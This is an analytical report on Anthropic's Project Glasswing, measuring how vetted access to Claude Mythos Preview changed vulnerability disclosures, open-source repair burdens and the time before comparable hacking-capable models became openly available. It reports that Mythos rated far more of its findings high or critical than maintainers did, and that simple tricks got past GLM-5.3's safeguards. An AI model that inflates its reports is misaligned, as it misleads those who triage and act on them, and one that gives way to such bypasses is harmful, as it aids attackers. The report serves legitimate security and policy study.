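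On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company still held the model back from the public because it knew of no developer that had built safeguards good enough to prevent misuse, although it expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Later in June, it nevertheless released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic let business customers have their code scanned by a newer model, Mythos 5, but gave them only the results and no direct access to the model.

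### Comparing firms with and without the model

Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, assembled records of 177,104 software flaws that became public between January 2024 and October 2026. Almost all are listed in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), an international catalogue. The records show which firm's product each flaw affected, when the flaw became public, and whether anyone has reported attackers using it. They often also name who found it.

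Simply counting flaws before and after April would be misleading, because AI tools were improving everywhere. Mosk therefore used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group of interest. The group of interest was the 12 launch partners and IBM, which joined in May, and the main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms. None of these firms could join, because Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, whereas other companies might have joined unannounced in June.

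| Flaws disclosed per month | October 2025 to March 2026 | April to September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Glasswing firm | 29 | 116 | × 4.0 |
| All Chinese firms together | 157 | 193 | × 1.2 |

If the Glasswing firms' disclosures had grown only as fast as the Chinese firms', they would have disclosed an average of about 36 flaws a month each. They disclosed about 3.2 times that number. Microsoft and Google dominate this simple calculation because they disclose far more flaws than the others. Mosk's main estimate, which gives each firm's proportional change equal weight, is about 2.2 times, with a margin of error from about 1.5 to 3.3.

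The method works only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without Project Glasswing. Nobody can check that directly, but Mosk found no significant difference in their trends before the partners got the model, and no effect in a placebo test that dated the launch a year earlier.

### More flaws found, and no slower repair

Much of the increase was in serious flaws. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, which could do the most damage, rose about two and a half times relative to Chinese firms, and disclosures of flaws that attackers can exploit remotely without a password about doubled. The median time between reserving a catalogue number for a flaw and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests that the firms were not clearing out old reports.

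Finding more flaws could have left engineers with less time to fix each one. Mosk tested this with flaws that the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers, had reported to software makers. These reports suit the test because their number did not depend on what Mythos Preview found. The Glasswing firms fixed the reported flaws about as fast as before or faster, and Mosk could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributors, which pass many fixes on to users, also kept up, with a median delay of one day.

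These measurements leave out any backlog of flaws that nobody has fixed or disclosed yet. Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by late May, while Mosk's main estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. The figures are not directly comparable, because the partners include organisations outside Mosk's sample and some repairs never receive a CVE number. But the gap is large enough that the firms may have had a large backlog.

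Independent researchers, who look for flaws in other companies' software and are often paid for each one they find, had no access to Mythos Preview. Mosk followed 7,237 of them. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than researchers who had never worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese code. They were as likely as before to report a flaw in a given month. If they did switch from searching code like Microsoft's to searching other companies' code, Project Glasswing also helped companies that weren't in it.

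The effect is small, though. For the 981 researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing code, it amounts to about one fewer flaw in that code every two years. Their output on that code was also declining gradually before the launch.

### How much was due to Mythos

Mythos Preview may not have caused all of the doubling relative to Chinese firms, because the Glasswing firms could already use several American frontier models and the Chinese firms could not use any. Anthropic released one of these models, Opus 4.6, to the public in February. When Mosk allowed for a separate effect from that month, the estimate for Mythos Preview fell from about 120% to about 63%, and Opus 4.6 was associated with a rise of about 57%. The 57% figure may exaggerate the role of Opus 4.6, since some partners were already using Mythos Preview in March.

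Mosk also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large non-Chinese companies, including Oracle, Intel and Adobe. The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by only about 40% relative to this group, with a wide margin of error. The comparison covers only April and May, before the June expansion, so it may have missed work that took longer to publish. It may also understate the effect because some of the 26 could have been among the unnamed organisations that already had the model. For example, TechBriefly's May article lists Cloudflare, one of the 26, as a partner that found 2,000 bugs. Mosk's data include no disclosures from Cloudflare for April or May, perhaps because a company that runs software on its own servers can often fix a flaw without publishing it.

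The credits for finding each flaw also suggest that Mythos explains only part of the increase in published flaws. Before the launch, the average Glasswing firm's own staff found about 4 of its published flaws a month, and afterwards they found 32. This is the most direct sign that access to Mythos helped. But reports by outsiders also rose, from about 18 to 54 a month, mostly from people who had no credited finds in 2024. Outsiders could use public AI models, so a good part of the increase probably would have happened without Project Glasswing.

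Oracle's numbers are harder to interpret because Anthropic has not published the list of who joined in the June expansion. Oracle's disclosures rose from 28 per month before the launch to 67 in April and May, and then to 719 per month from June to September, more than either Microsoft or Google. The increase would be striking evidence for vetted access if Oracle joined in June, but evidence that a company did not need Mythos if it used public tools.

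The comparison with China has other problems. A few makers of routers and similar equipment account for a large share of the Chinese flaws, and Chinese law requires companies to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what they can tell foreigners. If officials had become stricter in April, Chinese disclosures would have dropped and Mythos would have looked more effective than it was. Mosk looked for signs of this and found the opposite. After the launch, Chinese companies published 62 flaws a month in their own products, up from 46, and more independent researchers received credit for flaws in Chinese products. However, public records don't include any flaws that officials blocked from publication.

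Anthropic also chose its partners, which were among the world's largest technology companies. They had security teams that could check thousands of reports and the authority to change their own code. A hospital with the same access might have found many problems and fixed very few of them.

### What happened to attacks

Mosk found no sign that the rise in disclosures caused a rise in attacks, which was a risk because publishing more flaws gives attackers more to work with. Relative to Chinese firms, the share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by 0.9 percentage points, about two thirds of its earlier level of 1.4%. Most of this fall came from a drop in zero-days as a share of all disclosed flaws.

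The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited fell by two thirds, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. Between January 2024 and March 2026, the Glasswing firms together disclosed about 340 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them, or 1.9%, within three months. In April and May 2026, the firms disclosed about 675 a month. At that rate, the share would fall to about 1% even if attackers still exploited 6.5 of them.

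A fall like this in the exploited share is almost automatic. Companies often discover a zero-day by detecting an attack that uses it, whereas a model searching code mainly finds flaws that nobody is using. Adding thousands of those flaws to the total lowers the share even if none of them would ever have led to an attack. Mosk makes the same point and doesn't claim to have shown that Mythos Preview prevented attacks.

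The steady number is still useful evidence against the fear that mass disclosure would quickly cause mass exploitation. A widely used forecasting system rated the new flaws about as likely to be exploited as earlier ones, so the predicted number of attacks rose with disclosures, but the observed number did not. However, the forecasts depend partly on the type of flaw, so they may show only that the new flaws looked dangerous.

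The counts are too small to settle much, and Mosk calls the fall in the exploited share "suggestive rather than established". Mosk's margin of error for exploitation within three months runs from a fall of about two thirds to a rise of nearly 40%. The comparison with Chinese firms rests on only eight flaws in Chinese products that attackers exploited within three months, and security companies usually notice attacks on Chinese products much later. Before the launch, attackers had probably already prepared most of the zero-days they used in the summer of 2026, so any preventive effect would take time to appear.

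### Access or withholding

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to some defenders and withheld it from attackers and all other defenders. Mosk's results mostly concern the benefit of giving defenders access, since Microsoft could have searched its own code just as thoroughly if Anthropic had released the model to everyone.

Researchers can't measure what society gained from keeping Mythos Preview away from attackers, because there is no comparison in which attackers had it. They lacked the model whether they were targeting Microsoft or Huawei. The number of exploited flaws held steady, which would be expected if withholding worked, but also if attackers already had more flaws than they could use.

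In the study, Chinese firms, which were defenders without access to the model, disclosed 23% more flaws after the launch than before. Exclusion therefore did not make them worse at finding flaws, but they missed the larger gains that the partners made. Some displaced researchers also seem to have moved to Chinese products, which would have raised the Chinese count and made access look slightly less valuable than it was.

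Only April and May come close to a test of vetted access alone. From June, non-Chinese companies could also use Fable 5, a public model of the same class, while Anthropic's terms still excluded Chinese companies. Mosk's monthly estimates for the partners' first two months of access are fairly modest, at about 27% and 68%. In later months, they range from about 62% to 189%. Some of that growth may come from Fable 5. Some may also be a delayed result of early access, because a flaw found in April could easily take until July to fix and publish, and the data can't separate the two effects.

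The evidence supports the claim that well-resourced defenders used their head start, but it can't show that they needed exclusive access to do so.

### Counting repairs in open-source software

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview and its other models to search open-source software that outsiders maintain, where the results look much worse. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security researcher Patrick Garrity, counted 37,966 findings. Anthropic had listed 7,349 of them in its public ledger and marked 217 as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) breaks down the ledger as follows.

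| Status in the ledger, 2 November 2026 | Entries | Share of the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 | 66.2% |
| Not yet reported | 193 | 2.6% |
| Marked fixed | 217 | 3.0% |
| Duplicate | 1,654 | 22.5% |
| Withdrawn | 419 | 5.7% |
| Total | 7,349 | 100% |

Press reports have given inconsistent percentages, partly because they divide by different totals. Poireault's article says the 4,866 reported flaws are almost 13% of the 5,276 left after removing duplicates and withdrawals, but 4,866 is 92% of 5,276 and 13% of all 37,966 findings. The article also says less than 0.5% of all findings have been fixed, but 217 out of 37,966 is 0.6%.

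The share of reported flaws that maintainers have patched is a fairer measure of repairs than either 0.6% or 3%, because maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has told them about. The 37,966 may also include flaws that aren't real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines that figure as every distinct crash or suspected flaw that its models produced, before anyone had checked them.

Anthropic's dashboard (2026) shows more repairs for the same date, with 629 patches for 5,087 reported flaws (12.4%). Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two counts and found that the 629 include the 217 entries marked fixed. Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which it knows maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report.

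The larger figure also means that patching was faster than VulnCheck reports. VulnCheck counts only 15 new fixes in the two months before November. But Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted a dashboard total of 421 patches in September, so maintainers had released about 208 more by November. VulnCheck also treats the jump in duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic held them back. But Anthropic defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of its own findings. Garrity's September count is better evidence of rediscovery, because it includes 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

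Even by Anthropic's figures, repair was slow. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches as of 22 May. If all 629 patches released by November fixed flaws from that group, about three in five of those flaws still had no known patch more than five months later. The true share is probably higher, because this assumption is the most generous possible, although a few of the 1,596 may since have turned out to be duplicates.

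All of this is consistent with Mosk, because the ledger covers only open-source flaws that Anthropic reported to other people. It leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find with Mythos Preview and fix in their own products. VulnCheck observed that Anthropic gets credit for only 442 of the 93,450 flaws catalogued in 2026 (0.5%), but that count also leaves out the partners' discoveries. Mosk's main estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month from the 13 firms, while open-source maintainers patched 629 of Anthropic's findings in total. Disclosures are not the same as patches, but it seems clear that repair went much better where the people who had the model also owned the code.

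### The experience of curl

Each report takes time to check, even if it is wrong. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a free data-transfer program that much other software relies on. In May, he received five supposedly confirmed findings from Mythos. According to Cornelißen, hours of checking showed that only one was a real flaw, and it was of low severity. Garrity reports that three of the others were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug.

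By November, Stenberg had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that VulnCheck tallied, 19 were not security flaws, 6 were real but of low severity, and 9 were awaiting a decision. Curl rejected 76% of the 25 reports it had decided on. The usual figure, 56%, includes the 9 undecided reports in the total.

Anthropic's dashboard, by contrast, gives a true positive rate of 94.2%, but only for the 6,376 findings that outside security firms had reviewed, about 17% of the total. The firms counted a finding as valid even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers were unlikely to fix it. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 (63%) had gone to maintainers without the firms' review. VulnCheck links the November curl reports to OSS Scanner, a service that skips human checking, so they don't directly contradict the 94.2%. The five findings from May are stronger evidence against that rate, although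 five is a tiny sample and curl's code may be unusually clean.

The model also tends to overstate the severity of its findings. According to Garrity, among findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical severity, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Volunteers with limited time therefore cannot tell from the label which report to read first.

Anthropic launched OSS Scanner in October because it remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings" (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). Projects that sign up receive reports straight from the model. Maintainers learn about real flaws sooner, but they must do the checking that paid reviewers would otherwise do. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says the service is meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious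 flaws, which excludes many of the projects that most need help.

### A year of record patching

The open-source reports arrived during a general surge in reported flaws. VulnCheck counted 93,450 for 2026 up to early November, roughly as many as people catalogued in the previous two years combined. Project Glasswing cannot have caused all of this increase, since public models also find flaws, and part of it may come from more people looking. But the project's partners contributed a lot. In Mosk's data, Microsoft went from about 100 disclosures a month before the launch to 592 between June and September, and Google from 70 to 671.

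Someone has to install these patches. CESNET's *Overview of interesting vulnerabilities*, a November bulletin from the Czech academic network, listed 318 fixes for products from the software company Atlassian and 204 for Google's Chrome browser. An organisation that runs Atlassian's products on its own servers may have to test and install those fixes itself. Mosk's data stop when the maker releases a patch, so the study can't show whether users became safer. The Moody's scans from early 2026 suggest that many organisations would have taken about three months to install a patch.

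Installing patches faster has its own risks. After a run of large technology failures in November, the Associated Press reported that the US director of national intelligence had attributed an outage at the National Security Agency to hurried patching of flaws that AI had found (*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, 2026). Officials and companies found no evidence that the outages shared a cause, but this one case suggests that the recent pace of patching can strain even an agency with a lot of technical expertise. An operator that waits a week to test each patch will avoid some outages but be open to attack for a week longer.

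### Who gained the head start

Large American technology companies benefited most clearly. They had the model first, could pay people to check its findings, and could change their own code. Their customers also benefited if they installed the updates. The June expansion brought in hospitals and utilities, but nobody has published comparable data on what they did with the model. Chinese and Russian companies got no access, which also harms people elsewhere who use Chinese routers and cameras.

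Much of the extra work fell on people who had not asked for it. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, writes that unpaid volunteers do most of the security checking and patching for open-source JavaScript software. The foundation that coordinates much of this work paused its security operations for almost three weeks from 17 September, after a similar break by curl over the summer, but still published a record 34 flaws that month. In October, curl began sending reports of low- and medium-severity flaws to its public issue tracker because it had too many to keep handling them in private. An article reposted on longform.social notes that some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

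Anthropic recognised the problem early, saying in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. In August it announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, but The Next Web describes that money as credits, like the $100 million at the launch. Credits can pay for a model to suggest patches, which may save maintainers some time, but not for a person to decide whether a patch is safe to ship. The $4 million in donations could pay for that, but Anthropic had sent reports to 680 projects by November, and an equal split would give each of them less than $6,000.

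A longer delay before general release would therefore have helped Microsoft more than volunteer maintainers. Microsoft could have used another six months to work through its queue. The volunteers already had more reports than they could read, so more time would have helped them mainly if someone had paid for more people.

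## How long withheld AI capabilities stayed out of general reach

How much time withholding a capability gives defenders depends partly on what counts as general reach, because a developer may sell public access to a hosted model with filters months before anyone can run a similar model without them. Honest users can use the capability once the hosted model appears, but criminals may have to wait for open weights or a leak.

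### Nine months of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could continue an opening line for several coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. The company published a technical description immediately but released only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November.

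*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives OpenAI's reasons for the delay. Larger versions tended to write more reliably, so OpenAI could study how people used a small one before deciding whether to release the next. It also hoped the delay would give researchers time to reduce the risk and the public time to become a little more distrustful of what it read. The later experiments on warnings make that last hope look unwise, because people who become more distrustful also reject more true news.

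Researchers used the delay to study the model. OpenAI negotiated access for four outside organisations. Cornell University studied how easily the text fooled people, the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model, the University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still detect the text after someone had retrained the model. In May, OpenAI also published samples from all four versions, including the two it was still withholding, so that anyone could train a detector on them. The samples were almost useless to spammers. OpenAI's detector eventually recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too unreliable to use alone. Cornell found that each increase in the model's size did less to make its text convincing, which made releasing the full model look less risky.

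There is much less evidence that newspapers, schools or social networks changed their defences in 2019 because of GPT-2. OpenAI briefed Congress and spoke to companies that disinformation campaigns might target, but the clearest changes were among AI developers. Solaiman and colleagues report that the makers of GROVER, another text generator, also released it in steps, and that the company Hugging Face decided to keep some of its own models private. The delay produced knowledge about the model and changed some developers' release practices, but it led to little visible preparation by anyone else.

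A student at the Technical University of Munich built a copy of OpenAI's model and planned to publish it, but decided not to after talking to researchers. Two students at Brown University published their copy in August, partly to show that it could be done. Salesforce released a slightly larger language model the following month. Withholding therefore kept models of this size out of general reach for about six months, and OpenAI's last two and a half months of withholding protected very little. OpenAI admitted that secrecy could no longer work, since it had described the model and released smaller versions.

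OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse and found some people discussing it, mostly without the skill to do it. The company attributed the discussion to press coverage of its own announcement, a small example of the attention hazard that Bostrom described. The discussion had declined by mid-May. By November, OpenAI had seen no one build a harmful tool with the model, and it concluded that the threat from less skilled users was "not as immediate as we previously thought". It could not rule out misuse by governments or well-organised criminals, because they don't plan in public.

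Some AI researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention. The lack of visible misuse is consistent with both that accusation and honest caution about a model whose effects nobody had measured. A company that wanted only publicity would have had little reason to negotiate research agreements with four institutions, or to release the model once the evidence looked reassuring.

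### Leaks and competitors

OpenAI kept control of its own copy. Stability AI's Stable Diffusion leaked, but the company had already planned to release it, so the leak only made it available sooner.

Meta's loss was more serious. On 24 February 2023, it announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. A week later, someone had posted them on a public forum. Every approved researcher received a complete copy, so a single careless or dishonest recipient could make the models public. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, by contrast, use Claude Mythos Preview on hosted servers and never hold its weights, which makes it much easier to keep access limited to vetted users. Meta still published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, that July, according to Lambert's (2026) timeline in *Open Language Models*.

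Voice cloning reached the public without a leak when the start-up ElevenLabs opened its service to everyone in January 2023. Within days, people were using it to fake celebrities' voices. Microsoft and Meta each announced a voice-cloning system that year but kept it private. In March 2024, OpenAI demonstrated Voice Engine, which could copy a voice from a 15-second recording, and limited it to a few partners because of the risk of fraud. This kept criminals from using OpenAI's product but did little to stop them from cloning voices. OpenAI's announcement did include useful advice, such as that banks should stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity, but banks had needed that advice at least a year earlier.

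### From Mythos Preview to open weights

The record for hacking ability is more detailed, because government institutes have tested many models on the same tasks. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days later. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found GPT-5.5 to be the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations. Sixteen days is far too short to build a model in response, so OpenAI must already have been close behind.

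GPT-5.5 was weaker than Mythos Preview at writing exploits, and its public version also had limits. According to Mosk, both OpenAI and Anthropic restrict high-risk hacking in their public models and offer less restricted versions only to vetted security professionals.

Anthropic took the same approach on 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, when it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. Automatic checks block requests for advanced help with attacks. The public got most of this class of model's abilities, while Anthropic tried to keep withholding the most dangerous ones.

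Other models were quickly gaining the same ability, though filters restricted its use. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) notes that four publicly released closed models had by then completed the 32-step simulated network attack that Mythos Preview had been the first to finish. The best two succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. The institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so these results reflect the models' underlying skill rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

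Kimi K3 completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview, according to Mosk. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attacking, and Moonshot published its weights later that month. In less than four months, anyone could get an unfiltered model that could sometimes do what had made Mythos Preview famous. Kimi K3 was still clearly weaker. On a test of writing exploits for 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, whereas the best American models did so for about 20.

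GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights in August, came closer. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without help, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same tricks did not work on the safeguarded Claude models. In June, Anthropic had expected many developers to have such models within 6 to 12 months, so by its account the first open one arrived early.

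Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if people think open models are dangerous, but there is independent evidence of GLM-5.3's skill. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the model fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. The model turned them into working attacks on six recent versions of the browser, using about $1,000 of computing each time. Working from a fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw.

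GLM-5.3 may not have matched Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combined many tests into a single index and found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so its score matches the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. Perhaps GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview, but less reliably or on easier targets.

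### A model with the hacking material taken out

Moonshot changed its approach for its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing hacking material from the text and practice exercises it used for training. It released the model as a hosted service on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. The company told Baptista (2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*) that it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

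*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports Moonshot's results on its own test of finding and exploiting software flaws.

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. A model seems able to learn much of what it needs for hacking from ordinary programming. This fits Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview, which it never trained specifically to hack.

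Moonshot kept its promise in a narrow sense, because DeepSeek's model already scored higher and was free to download. The cuts therefore gave no protection against attackers who could use DeepSeek's model instead. They would matter more if every open-weight developer made them. Anyone with the weights can also try to train the missing skill back in, and Moonshot's scores don't show how hard that would be.

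### How far behind open models are

Individual cases can mislead, so several groups have measured how far open-weight models generally lag behind closed ones. They usually take an open model's score at release, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and count the months between the two releases.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the lag in hacking ability by comparing two Chinese open-weight models with earlier American ones. The estimate applies to the best open models, not to all Chinese AI. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated network attack, it matched a model almost seven months older. The corresponding gap in 2025 was 6 to 10 months.

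AISI treats the simulated attack as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations than short tasks. But a longer gap on long attacks is plausible. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suggests in the newsletter Import AI (2026) that open models can look strong while generalising less well, and a 32-step attack gives a model many more chances to get stuck than a short exercise does. A longer gap would matter in practice because real intrusions resemble the long attack more than the short exercise.

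*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figures for general ability. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach its score. By 3 December, the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. A single figure can mislead because the gap shrinks suddenly with each good open release and then grows by a day every day.

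Averages vary less than individual cases. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, using a different measure based on the length of tasks that models can complete. These results agree fairly well, but all of them may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not. However, according to the post, outside companies sometimes run open models badly, which would make the gap on private tests look too big.

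Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring every model with one set of tests, because each test reflects what was difficult for models when it was written. Once the leading models solve nearly everything in a test, their scores have little room to rise, and weaker models seem to catch up.

The table lists the cases and the measured gaps. The last column gives the reason for treating the later system as a match, and some of these reasons are much stronger than others.

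| Capability, and when it first appeared | Later availability | Lag | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full size, February 2019 | Students' copy, August 2019 | 6 months | Similar size and design |
| GPT-2, full size, February 2019 | OpenAI's release, November 2019 | 9 months | Same model |
| Stable Diffusion, hosted, 2022 | Leaked weights | 12 days | Same model |
| LLaMA, 24 February 2023 | Leaked weights, early March 2023 | 1 week | Same model |
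| Voice Engine, March 2024 | ElevenLabs, January 2023 | None | Similar product |
| Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | GPT-5.5, hosted, 23 April | 16 days | Both completed a simulated attack |
| Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | Claude Fable 5, hosted, 9 June | 63 days | Same class of model |
| Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | Kimi K3, open weights, late July | Under 4 months | Completed the simulated attack once in 10 attempts |
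| Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | GLM-5.3, open weights, August | About 4 months | Anthropic's judgement |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | GLM-5.2, open weights, June | 4 months | Short hacking tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | GLM-5.2, open weights, June 2026 | Almost 7 months | Simulated attack |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, open weights, 4 November | 64 days | General index |
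| Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | Amazon Ergo, open weights, 1 December | 175 days | General index |

Scores from different tests are not directly comparable. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 81% comes from Moonshot's private test, so it does not show that the model beat the leading American models, which averaged 76.2% on the institutes' test of writing exploits. Scores on the same test can also change between rounds. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 on the institutes' test in the figures Mosk cites and 24.4 in the July results reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

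All these lags start when a developer first shows or releases a model. As Raschka points out, companies may have had equally capable private models for some time before then, so the actual proliferation lags may be longer.

### What sets the lag

Training costs limit who can copy a model, but they fall quickly. The Brown students needed about $50,000 worth of cloud computing to reproduce GPT-2. Copying a frontier model still costs far more, but less than building the original. On Epoch AI's general index, OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, scores 148, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about a tenth as much computing as training GPT-5. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and neither model's estimate includes failed experiments.

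Running the models gets cheaper too. For hacking tasks that both models could always solve, AISI calculated a cost of $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later. This strongly supports Toner's argument that a fixed capability becomes steadily harder to control. But running the largest open models still takes money and skill. Kimi K3 has nearly three trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within about a year. A lone amateur who can't rent servers may therefore wait several months longer than a criminal gang that can.

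Even without leaked weights, developers could catch up sooner by distilling a hosted model, which means training their own model on its answers. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable to improve Kimi K3. If that is true, a hosted release can help competitors, and withholding a model completely might keep its capabilities out of general reach for longer.

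The Decoder suggests that distillation would also explain why Kimi K3 was much better at general work than at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced attack requests, so Fable's answers would contain few examples of hacking for Moonshot to copy. If so, filters slow down imitation as well as misuse, but it is doubtful that this protection lasts. Three months later, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved well over twice as many tasks as Kimi K3 on Moonshot's test, even though hacking material had been removed from its training.

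Competitors' choices seem to matter more than theft for the strongest models. OpenAI could have kept GPT-5.5 private, and Z.ai could have offered GLM-5.3 only as a hosted service. The best open models are now Chinese, so Beijing strongly influences the lag. Baptista reports that in October China proposed banning exports of AI tools for generating malware and restricting exports of tools for finding flaws. If such rules stopped Chinese companies from publishing strong models, attackers would have to use the best American open model. On Raschka's figures, the general gap in early December would then have been about six months instead of three. The US has done less about open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of models for hacking risk do not appear to cover them.

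GPT-2 gives some support to the fear that announcing a capability spurs imitation. People learned from OpenAI's announcement that the model was worth copying and from its paper how to copy it, and the decision to withhold it gave the Brown students an extra reason to try. Mythos Preview shows little sign of this effect. OpenAI's competing model and the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro were both ready too soon to be reactions. DeepSeek's model came out later in April and was already only five months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks. If the announcement had made Chinese companies hurry, GLM-5.3 should have been unusually close to the frontier, but its gap of 6 to 7 months on Barry's index was at the upper end of AISI's earlier range. Companies were already competing to build models that write better code, and hacking ability came with that. Anthropic also kept its methods private, whereas OpenAI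 had published the design of GPT-2. One case can't rule out a smaller effect, but the evidence so far suggests that explaining how a model was built helps imitators much more than warning about its capabilities.

### Defences that take years

The lag of four to seven months that AISI measured is long enough for some repairs. PHP's maintainers took 71 days to produce their patches, and the median organisation in the Moody's data took 87 days to repair a flaw that attackers were known to exploit. A repair at that pace would take 158 days, or just over five months. It could fit inside the lag, but only if someone found the flaw immediately, and half of organisations would take longer. The same repair would take far longer than the 64 days that separated Kimi K3.1 Pro from Claude Fable 5.1.

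Many other defences are much slower. A hospital may need years to replace equipment whose maker no longer updates it, and governments need years to build up stockpiles or rewrite old software. A five-month lag covers about 14% of a three-year programme. Delaying the next model by another five months doesn't solve this, because defenders then face a stronger model before they have finished preparing for the first.

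Frontier models improve a lot even in the time open models take to catch up. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking task a frontier model could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the frontier model would handle tasks 1.8 times as long after four months and 2.8 times as long after seven. So when open models reach the level that defenders first prepared for, the closed models that attackers will have next can already handle tasks two or three times as long.

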